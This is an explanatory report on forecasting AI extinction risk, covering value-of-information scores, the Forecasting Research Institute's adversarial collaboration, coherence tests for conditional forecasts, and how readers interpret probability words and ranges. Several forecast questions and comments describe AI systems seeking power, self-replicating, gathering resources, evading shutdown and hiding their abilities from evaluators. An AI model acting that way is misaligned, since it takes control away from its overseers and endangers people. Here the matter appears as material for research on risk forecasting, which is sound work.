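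In a technical note, McCaslin and colleagues equate the divergence for a positive answer with the fall in entropy after that answer, but the two are equal only on average over the possible answers. A single answer can make a person less certain. If A learns that alignment is hard, A's estimate moves from 10% to 64%, which is closer to 50%, so A's entropy doubles from 0.325 to 0.653. The divergence is still positive because A's estimate has changed a great deal.

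A forecaster who puts the risk at one in a million can't get a high score from any question, because there is almost no uncertainty to remove. So the Institute divides the information score by the highest score that the forecaster could get, which is the score of a question that would settle the outcome entirely. This maximum equals the entropy of the forecaster's current probability. The result is the *share of maximum information*, which the Institute calls "POM VOI", where "POM" stands for "percentage of maximum".

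The table compares A and B with the two forecasters whom the Institute uses to illustrate a good crux, one worried and one skeptical.

| | Present estimate | Possible estimates after the answer | Information score | Maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1%, 10% or 64% | 0.129 | 0.325 | 40% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.325 | 0% |
| Worried forecaster | 25% | 6.2% or 29.7% | 0.029 | 0.562 | 5% |
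| Skeptic | 1% | 3.37% or 0.41% | 0.005 | 0.056 | 9.5% |

The worried forecaster's question has more than five times the information score of the skeptic's, but it removes a smaller share of the uncertainty. Forecaster A's 40% is far higher than either share because A is an invented example of someone who thinks one question matters enormously.

A question with a high share may still not be worth answering. With the 4-unit safeguard, the skeptic's estimate stays below 8% whether the answer is yes or no, so the answer's decision value is zero. The worried forecaster's estimate falls below 8% for only one of the two answers, so learning the answer is worth 0.18 units. It would be worth something to the skeptic only if the safeguard cost between about 0.2 and 1.7 units.

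The two measures can also give different weight to the same answer. Two-thirds of A's information score comes from the chance of learning that alignment is hard, because that would change A's estimate most, but all of the decision value comes from the chance of learning that it is easy. A government that used the information score to choose research might look for signs of danger when it would gain more from evidence of safety.

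### Whether an answer would narrow a disagreement

The Institute uses a related score, the *value of discrimination*, to look for questions whose answers would bring two people's estimates closer together. The score is the divergence between their present estimates minus the divergence they should expect after learning the answer. The Institute measures divergence in both directions because nobody knows which person is right. To get the expected divergence, it averages the divergences that would remain after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. The two people may disagree about those probabilities, so the Institute uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

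A question's value for reducing disagreement can be negative. Suppose A and B both estimate the risk at 10%. If they learn whether alignment is easy or hard, A's estimate will change and B's won't. The answer would be very informative for A, but both should expect it to create a disagreement.

Questions that are informative for both people can have the same effect. Suppose the worried forecaster and the skeptic in the table had the same question in mind. A yes would bring them close together, at 6.2% and 3.37%. A no, which both think is four times as likely, would leave them further apart than before, at 29.7% and 0.41%. Weighted by those odds, the average gap would still be 24 percentage points, and the Institute's measure of disagreement would rise by about 30%.

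Each person's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, must average to their present estimate. So if two people assign the same probabilities to the answers, and the more worried one remains more worried after every answer, the average gap between their estimates will equal the present gap. They can expect a smaller gap only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

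For example, suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 1%, and they disagree about whether AI systems will show some dangerous ability by 2030:

| | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Present estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 80% | 24% | 4% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 20% | 4.2% | 0.2% | 1% |

The compromise probability of a yes is 50%. The gap is 19 points now, and it will be 19.8 points after a yes or 3.8 after a no, averaging 11.8. By the Forecasting Research Institute's measure, the question would remove 58% of the disagreement. Among real questions, the best shared crux in the 2023 exercise would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between the median pair. The Institute doubts that any single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, because if such a question existed, people would already disagree less.

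### The conditional trees study

A *conditional tree* is a diagram of events that might happen before some distant outcome. It shows the probability of each event and the forecaster's estimate of how likely the outcome is if that event happens. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews based on such trees would produce questions that are more informative about human extinction from AI by 2100 than those on forecasting websites.

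The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person named the events that would change their estimate the most, usually ones that might happen by 2030, 2050 and 2070. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely. The researchers offered $1,000 to people whose interviews led to the best questions. A team of writers then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

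Eight superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.25% on average, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these forecasts and other rankings to shorten the list, then asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, who put the risk at 17% on average, each answered a few of the same questions. For comparison, seven or eight of the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold.

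Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. These are some of the average shares of maximum information:

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
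| AI systems deny many people access to voting, money, movement, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Nobody has built an aligned AGI | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
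| AI matches human intelligence (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, and the experts preferred questions about alignment and advanced abilities. A government choosing what to research would therefore have to decide whose uncertainty to reduce. The two groups also interpreted the question about aligned AGI differently. The experts would become more worried if nobody had built aligned AGI by 2070. The superforecasters would become slightly less worried on average, perhaps because they would take this to mean that nobody had built an AGI of any kind.

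The experts' preferred questions also take longer to answer. Their average share was 5.9% for questions with deadlines from 2040 to 2070 and 0.63% for questions due by 2030. If the experts are right, the most informative evidence about how dangerous AI is may not arrive for decades.

McCaslin and colleagues think governments may be paying too much attention to AI abilities and investment, and too little to alignment and actual harm. The popular websites have the same emphasis, with alignment making up about 12% of the topic labels on their AI questions and harm 7%, compared with 20% for each in the interview questions. The evidence for this view is mixed, because the superforecasters' third-best question was about revenue.

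### How far to trust the scores

The 3.55% average comes from only eight people, and one of them accounts for most of it. This person gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would deny people access to basic services on the scale described, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which works out at 25% of the maximum. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. The average for the top question, which seven people rated, also depended heavily on one strong opinion. The researchers kept such answers in the averages because an unusual view in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. They found no statistically significant difference between any two individual questions, so their order in the table could easily change in another study.

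The ninefold advantage is also partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. The shorter list included the interview questions that the same superforecasters had scored highest in the quick round, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. A test of the interviews alone would compare random questions from both sources. The researchers also included two questions from the bottom half of the interview list, and the superforecasters gave these shares of 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the popular questions. The best interview questions may still be much better than anything on the platforms, but a typical one might not be.

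The advantage holds only for superforecasters. The experts rated 13 questions, and the popular one about AI matching human intelligence came third. People also didn't post questions on those websites to forecast extinction, so it isn't surprising that forecasts about AI-made films and chess-playing language models had shares of about zero.

The answers to several questions together can change people's estimates much more than the answer to one. Seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of their best questions, about mass deaths, denial of services, power-seeking and pathogens. By then two of them had raised their estimates of extinction, and the group's average was 0.94%. If all four events happened, their average estimate would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. The rise to 10% would be enough to justify the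 4-unit safeguard, but none of the group's average estimates for the simpler combinations of deaths and pathogens would be.

The method takes a lot of work, including hours of each forecaster's time. Experts were also much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

### Answers that come too late

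The superforecasters' most informative question is about AI killing more than a million people. A yes would raise their estimate of extinction about 23-fold on average, but a government that waited for it before acting would have let the disaster happen. A yes also requires a panel of experts to judge that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the danger of similar events, so it would come only after that response had failed.

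The information score treats an answer in 2027 the same as an answer in 2099. By definition, the question with the highest possible score is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but a yes would come only with the extinction itself, when nobody could use it. A forecaster looking for the highest score will tend to choose events close to the catastrophe, which are strong evidence about it but leave little time to prevent it.

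The question about pathogens is probably more useful despite its lower score. The question is whether experts think that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be practical to make at fairly low cost. A government could learn the answer before anyone made such a pathogen, in time to tighten controls on DNA synthesis. A "no" on mass deaths would also be useful, but it would not arrive until the 2050 deadline, and most of the superforecasters already expect it.

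Warnings raise a further problem, because an incident that suggests AI is dangerous might also frighten governments into acting. A reader of McCaslin and colleagues' online summary was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had denied people basic services than if they hadn't. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that the experts might not expect this kind of incident to prompt a useful response. In the 2023 exercise, which included many of the same people, the worried group would have lowered its estimate after incidents in which AI killed large numbers of people, mostly because it expected society to react.

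Forecasters may lower their risk estimate given a warning because they expect the government to respond to it. A government should be careful with such an estimate, because relaxing in response to the lower figure would remove the reason it fell. Like a headline figure, a single estimate given the warning includes a guess about how the government will respond, and so does any information score based on it.

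### Use of the scores in 2025 and 2026

McCaslin and colleagues hoped that forecasting websites would rank questions by how informative they are. No public site did this in 2024. They posted several of their best questions on Metaculus and Manifold, and suggested asking the participants again after 2030 to see whether their estimates had changed as they predicted.

The idea has influenced the Forecasting Research Institute's later work, at least informally. A reader of the announcement of LEAP, the Institute's panel of AI experts, urged it to focus more on cruxes than on numerical estimates. The Institute's team replied that the two are closely related because questions about cruxes have a high value of information. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of the panel from November and December 2025 that focused on one mechanism,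 the possibility that AI will speed up its own development until its abilities grow explosively. People can choose questions this way without calculating a score, but a score would let them check whether the answers would change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Researchers can also calculate scores from conditional estimates that forecasters have already published, if they know how likely each forecaster thought the condition was. In the 2025 survey on language models and biological weapons, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists. If a forecaster with those estimates had seen a 10% chance of this happening before the end of 2026, the question's share of maximum information would have been about 7.5%, higher than for any question the superforecasters rated in the conditional trees study. With a 1% chance, the share would have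 been 0.6%. Most participants expected this to take much longer, so many of them would have given the question a low score a few months before a model met the condition.

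## Whether forecasters can say how evidence would move them

Forecaster A's mixture is useful only if A correctly predicts how the evidence would change the estimate. A expects to say 64% after learning that alignment is hard. If A would actually say only 20%, a government that relied on the mixture would have planned for the wrong risk, and any information score based on the mixture would also be wrong.

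Anyone can check today whether A's numbers are consistent, but we can only find out whether A would really move to 64% by asking again once the evidence arrives.

### The coherence test

By the rule of total probability, a forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to give later, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and sees a 30% chance that an AI company will release an alarming new model within a year. They expect to say 20% after such a release and to stay at 10% otherwise. The weighted average is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%, or 13%, which is inconsistent with their current estimate of 10%.

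The forecasters could raise today's estimate from 10% to 13%, or keep it at 10% and accept that a year without an alarming model should lower it to about 5.7%. The second option is easy to overlook because a quiet year doesn't feel like evidence.

If they change nothing, they can lose money whatever happens. Suppose they sell a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, at their fair price of $10. They also pay $3 for a ticket that pays $10 if the alarming model appears, which is fair at a 30% chance. A year later, they buy back the catastrophe ticket at their new price. If the model has appeared, that price is $20, so they lose $10 on the catastrophe ticket and collect $10 on the other, which leaves them down the $3 they paid for it. If the model hasn't appeared, the price is still $10, so they break even on the catastrophe ticket and lose the $3.

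The test applies to the average of a forecaster's possible future estimates, so a forecaster can consistently say that their estimate will *probably* rise. Someone whose estimate is 10% might see a 90% chance of moving to 11% and a 10% chance of falling to 1%. The average also has to include futures where the catastrophe has already happened and the right estimate is 100%. If someone puts the risk at 15% by 2050 and 25% by 2100, and is still alive in 2050, they should expect to give about 12% for the rest of the century.

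The test applies only to changes that evidence would justify. People who know they panic after frightening news reports can predict the panic without raising their estimate now.

### Expecting to become more worried

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith describes a familiar pattern in which a company releases a new model such as GPT-4, people try it, and many who weren't worried about misaligned AI become much more worried. This makes sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so much so soon, or if they get other unexpected evidence, such as worried experts signing letters and quitting their jobs. But people who saw all this coming should have been more worried beforehand.

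The coherence test limits the chance someone can give to a large rise in their own estimate. If their estimate is p, they can give at most a p/q chance of ever reaching a higher estimate q, because a greater chance would push the average of their possible future estimates above p. Someone at 1% can give at most a 10% chance of reaching 10%. If that person had thought there was an 80% chance of a model as good as GPT-4, and moved to 10% when it came out, their earlier estimate should have been at least 8% (80% of 10%).

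When many people become more worried at once, they may all be reacting to one surprise from the same model, so the shared rise doesn't show that any of them made this mistake. Repeated jumps are more suspicious. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 1% and then to 10% could, if coherent, have given at most a 1% chance of reaching 10% when they started. Carlsmith's rise from 5% to just over 10% is much less surprising, since a coherent person at 5% can give a nearly even chance of their estimate doubling.

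*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a skeptic who put the risk at 0.000001%. The skeptic saw perhaps a 50% chance of changing that figure in the next seven years and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. The skeptic then realised this suggested the figure might already be too low, and raised it tenfold. Later, the skeptic raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

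### A check that is easy to pass

Rosenberg and colleagues applied a version of the test to all their participants. Each person gave the probability of catastrophe, the probability that some event would happen, and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Together these three numbers determine the probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen. If that probability is below zero, the forecasts contradict each other.

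In their example, someone sees a 10% chance that Alice's meeting will end by 5:30 and a 50% chance that she will leave work on time if it does. The chance that she leaves on time must then be at least 5%, so the person can't consistently put it at 1%.

The researchers checked 647 sets of forecasts and dropped 13 (2%). Six were still incoherent after the researchers asked participants to revise them. The researchers assumed the other seven were mistakes because they implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100% if the event didn't happen.

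A 98% pass rate is not very impressive, because the test is often easy to pass. If a forecaster puts the risk at 25% and the chance of the event at 20%, any estimate of the risk conditional on the event, from 0% to 100%, will pass. Somebody who picked all three numbers at random would pass half the time. The test is stricter for skeptics. If they put the risk at 0.1% and the chance of the event at 5%, any conditional estimate above 2% fails. Even a skeptic who passes has shown only that the numbers are consistent, and might react quite differently from their estimate if the event happened.

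### Eight weeks of argument

These forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and Karger presented the exercise in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

The researchers chose 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament, nine superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, recommended many of them.

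Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, argued online and had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side every two weeks. On the calls, the researchers asked each person to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes together.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
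|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The median estimates of the worried participants and the skeptics moved slightly closer together, but little of this was due to the arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments or the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to take an interest. Among the skeptics, the median rose but the mean fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

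The worried group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, while the skeptical group's was 1%. The two groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Both knew, for instance, that the skeptics thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, and that the worried group thought alignment was hard and companies had reasons to rush. (Being able to summarise an argument is a fairly low bar, and some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them.)

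### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then answered 33 questions in about ten minutes each and four in about an hour each, all but one of them about events by 2030. These are some of the median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: skeptics | Worried group's risk if yes / no | Skeptics' risk if yes / no |
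|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
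| Top superforecasters think technology that could cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.00% / 0.10% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row can come from different people and don't have to pass the coherence test.)

The worried and skeptical groups were 70 percentage points apart on whether the US would require testing in the near future, but the answer wouldn't change the median risk estimate in either group. They agreed about the chance of a theoretical solution to alignment. Such a solution would greatly lower the worried group's risk estimates but wouldn't change the median skeptic's. On average, learning the answer to either question wouldn't narrow the gap between the groups.

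The question about evaluators such as METR (then called ARC Evals) did best. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, whose expected convergence was the median for all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a worried participant.

| | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Present estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (worried) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
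| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |

They are 22.7 points apart now. A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a no would narrow it to 19.2. The researchers use 22% as a compromise chance of a yes and put the expected gap at 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than today's. (Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7. The published figure seems to come from applying the 5% fall in their logarithmic measure of disagreement to the gap in percentage points.)

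By Yael's own probabilities, the average gap would stay at 22.7 points. It shrinks under the compromise only because the compromise makes a yes less likely. So the best crux in the study would narrow their disagreement mainly if nothing alarming turned up and Yael became less worried.

People on the same side can also react differently to the same answer. Another question was whether the world economy will grow by at least 15% in one year by 2070, measured against its previous peak. If it did, ten participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Vincent and Stella were both in the worried group, and their other answers imply present estimates of about 30% and 10%. Vincent would go to 60% because growth that fast would mean that AI was very powerful. Stella would go to 1%. The rules exclude output from AI that humans don't control,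 so Stella thought a yes would show that people had learned to control it. A yes would therefore almost triple the gap between their estimates.

### Near-agreement about the next thousand years

For the wider set of bad outcomes from AI, from extinction to a steep fall in well-being, the groups' median forecasts by period were:

| | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
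| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row matches the groups' overall figures of 40% and 30%. However, the skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, so the groups may be even closer than those totals suggest. Even if they agree on the total, they may still fear different outcomes, because it includes both extinction and a world where people survive but are miserable.

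The two groups also gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with 88% for the worried group and 90% for the skeptics. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having replaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that served their interests. If some participants thought it would and others didn't, their dates aren't comparable.

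Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast things will happen after AI becomes very capable, and questions that resolve by 2030 can provide little evidence about that.

### Why the 2030 questions explain so little

The simplest explanation is that the estimates run to 2100, and the seven years of evidence available by 2030 may not reveal much about the seventy years after that.

The skeptics' low estimates are another reason. By the p/q limit, someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, so the skeptics can't expect to close much of a 20-point gap, however good the questions are.

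The questions may also have been poor. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown. But a question about whether researchers would publish at least four examples of this by 2030 had no effect on the median person in either group. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce. Although 22 people spent two months looking for good questions, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that better ones exist and have invited readers to find them.

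Participants may have pictured different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI system that resists shutdown, a worried person might imagine one holding off a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine one that only technically meets the question's criteria. Their conditional estimates would then differ even if they would react the same way to the same event.

The researchers also asked about each event separately, so they couldn't measure how people would react to several together. The later conditional trees study suggests this matters, since four bad events together raised the superforecasters' average estimate about tenfold. But related events can also provide overlapping evidence. If evaluators found that an AI system could replicate itself, they would learn little from a second discovery that followed almost automatically from the first.

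Finally, the groups may disagree about how to reason. The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments are often wrong. The worried group thought that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, and that many things would have to go right for humans to survive. No single event by 2030 would settle which approach is better.

The evidence for this last explanation is that each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. The skeptics' question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the worried group's was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The participants presumably thought their peers would have good reasons for changing their minds, but someone who says they would follow people they trust hasn't said what evidence would persuade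 them.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the skeptics could still be surprised. They expected to learn little from the question about evaluators because most of them thought a yes answer was very unlikely. When the researchers recalculated the skeptics' median information score using the worried group's probabilities, it rose about 120-fold. If the worried group is right about what evaluators will find, the skeptics will change their minds much more than they expect.

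### What participants predicted and what they did

The worried participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates. Their median risk estimate was 20% if the US adopted at least four of 12 listed policy ideas by 2030, and 22.9% if it didn't. But during the project, one of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because governments and the public had started to pay attention. Two others gave similar reasons for lowering theirs from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%.

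Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. It may be, but the forecasters could also have had sound reasons. Governments might pass laws by 2030 because AI has become frightening, so a new law would be a sign of danger as well as a safeguard, whereas the attention in 2023 came before any disaster. A law is also a different event from a change in public mood, so the two need not affect a forecast in the same way.

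A question about public opinion has the same problem. The worried group's median risk estimate was 25% if at least 15% of Americans called AI the country's most important problem, and 20.5% if they didn't. So the group seemed to regard public alarm as a slightly bad sign, but the actual rise in public concern reassured several members.

Answers also depended on how long people thought. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. When worried participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk if the answer turned out to be yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, below where they started. The estimates made after about an hour ranged from 6% to 90%. A government using these figures to plan its response to a disaster could reach opposite conclusions depending on which set it read.

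Sixteen of the 22 participants changed their estimates, many for reasons that nobody would have listed as a condition. One corrected a typing error that had made the figure ten times too low. Another doubled their estimate because most people's were higher. A third participant went from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that the definition of economic collapse implied the death of at least 85% of the population. A forecast of how one piece of news would change an estimate can't be very precise if an hour's thought about a definition can change it by a third.

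Rosenberg and colleagues say that little evidence exists about this kind of conditional forecast, and that they don't know whether people make them accurately. Their comparison covers two months of news and doesn't follow participants past the point where one of the questions is answered. The surveys on biological weapons come closer to testing this, because a model did match the virologists, but most people in the later survey may never have given the earlier conditional estimate.

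### What would count as a yes

The question about evaluators could provide a better test, but its exact wording matters. It resolves as a yes if, by 31 December 2030, METR or a project with similar goals has established that leading AI models can do three things:

- make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help
- gather the resources they need to run and replicate
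- successfully resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

The models must show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. The evaluators decide what counts as effective, and if projects disagree, a panel of experts decides. An AI system that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers would not be enough unless an evaluator concluded that leading models had all three abilities.

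Some participants thought evading shutdown was much harder than the other criteria, since cloud providers keep logs that would help people find the copies. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post said one criterion would be much harder than the others for models that need specialised hardware, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

Others worried that a "yes" answer might be weak evidence. Blake noted that an evaluator might pressure a model into the behaviour, and would have given a far lower probability to a model doing it unprompted outside an evaluation. Another skeptic thought safety organisations had strong incentives to decide that the conditions had technically been met.

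Even clear evidence that an AI system could spread like a virus would move some forecasters in opposite directions. Kim, a skeptic, would raise their estimate of existential risk from 0.02% to 5%, because such a system would be "an incredibly scary thing". Ume, from the worried group, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume thought testers would avoid trying this with a dangerous system, and that a system able to do it would probably reveal its abilities only if it was aligned.

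### Asking the same people again

Most of the questions are due to be answered by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files contain each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so if the Institute asked the same people for new estimates, researchers could compare the two.

The comparison would need care because other evidence will have arrived by then. If evaluators report a yes and Kim says 1%, Kim may have misjudged the effect of the report, or may have moved to 5% and come back down after a breakthrough in alignment. Asking people for their estimates just before and just after each question is answered would help separate these cases. The researchers could also average over many people and questions to reduce the effect of unrelated news.

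A good record on other forecasts wouldn't replace this test. The short-run results of the 2022 tournament favour neither side so far. As the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again whether people who predict well over five to eight years have different views about long-term risk. Even if they do, someone can be good at predicting what AI will do by 2030 and still be wrong about how much that should change their estimate for 2100.

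## How audiences read single figures, ranges and conditions

Even if A is right about how evidence would change the estimate, the mixture helps a minister only if the minister understands it. Someone who reads "1%, 10% or 64%" might remember only the 64%, or decide that A has no idea. Researchers have tested how people read probability words, ranges around a number, and warnings that an estimate might change. Most of their experiments concern climate change, unemployment or military raids, so applying the results to human extinction takes some guesswork.

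### Probability words

Forecasters who decline to give a number usually describe the risk in words. In 1961, President Kennedy's military chiefs put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to him that it had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

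The IPCC's scale gives each term a numerical definition, which should prevent this kind of mistake. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the scale in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. They asked 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time.

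"Very unlikely" means less than 10% on the IPCC's scale. Of the people who could open the table, only 7.5% gave a range entirely below 10%, and 52% gave one entirely above it. Without the table, the figures were 4.6% and 51%, so the definitions barely helped with this term. (One of the "very unlikely" sentences had a confusing double negative, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.)

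The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this research and notes that readers overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. Existential risks are mostly at the low end, where the error can be very large. In the studies that *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, so a reader told that it would be "rare" could imagine a risk a hundred times as high.

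Experts also vary what they mean by a probability word depending on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when the subject was avalanches, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. They may have felt that even a 10% chance of an avalanche is high. An AI researcher who calls extinction "likely" might be thinking the same way.

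Official scales define the same probability terms differently. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used the American intelligence agencies' scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. An American intelligence analyst would call a 15% risk "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely".

Putting a number beside each probability term helps readers interpret it as intended. Budescu's group later tested about 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, and this rose to 40% when the numbers were included. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) created scales based on evidence about how people understand the terms. Readers understood these better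 than the scales that the IPCC and the American and British intelligence agencies were using.

Even with better definitions, the IPCC's scale would be too coarse for existential risk. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. That includes both the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI and Ord's estimate of one in a million for asteroids, so a government given only the term couldn't tell which risk was larger.

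### Ranges and trust

Scientists often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with 4,249 people in four online experiments and 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines the four online experiments and gives the effects in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

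| Compared with the figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made people see the number as less certain but hardly affected their trust in whoever produced it. When a BBC article gave unemployment as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)", readers likewise thought the number was slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

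The third experiment, about a fall of 116,000 in unemployment, is relevant to Forecaster C, who gives only "1% to 64%". Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" to the figure had no significant effect on trust in the number, but giving the range without the figure reduced trust by about a third of a standard deviation. This is some evidence for showing a central figure along with the range. It isn't conclusive, because writing "±99,000" after the figure also reduced trust in that experiment, while a similar format in the next one didn't.

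Readers may trust a range without understanding it. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. If people read estimates of AI risk the same way, "5% to 20%" and "0.01% to 60%" could seem about equally uncertain to them, though any risk in the first range should worry a government much more than a risk of 0.01%.

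Existential risk is also politically charged, and the fourth experiment, which was about migration to Britain, is fairly reassuring on that point. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but their attitudes didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

All these numbers describe the present or the recent past, and statisticians can count unemployed people. Forecasts may be different. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists when an estimate of future COVID-19 deaths was a range than when it was a single number. An estimate of AI risk is much more like a contested forecast of deaths than like an unemployment figure, so this result should count for a lot, though it is only one study.

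Van der Bles and colleagues also measured trust immediately after people read the text, so they didn't test how trust changes when an estimate is later revised, as A's would be if A learned that alignment is hard. Warning readers early that the figure could reach 64% might protect A's reputation, but it might also lead them to conclude that the original 10% was worthless.

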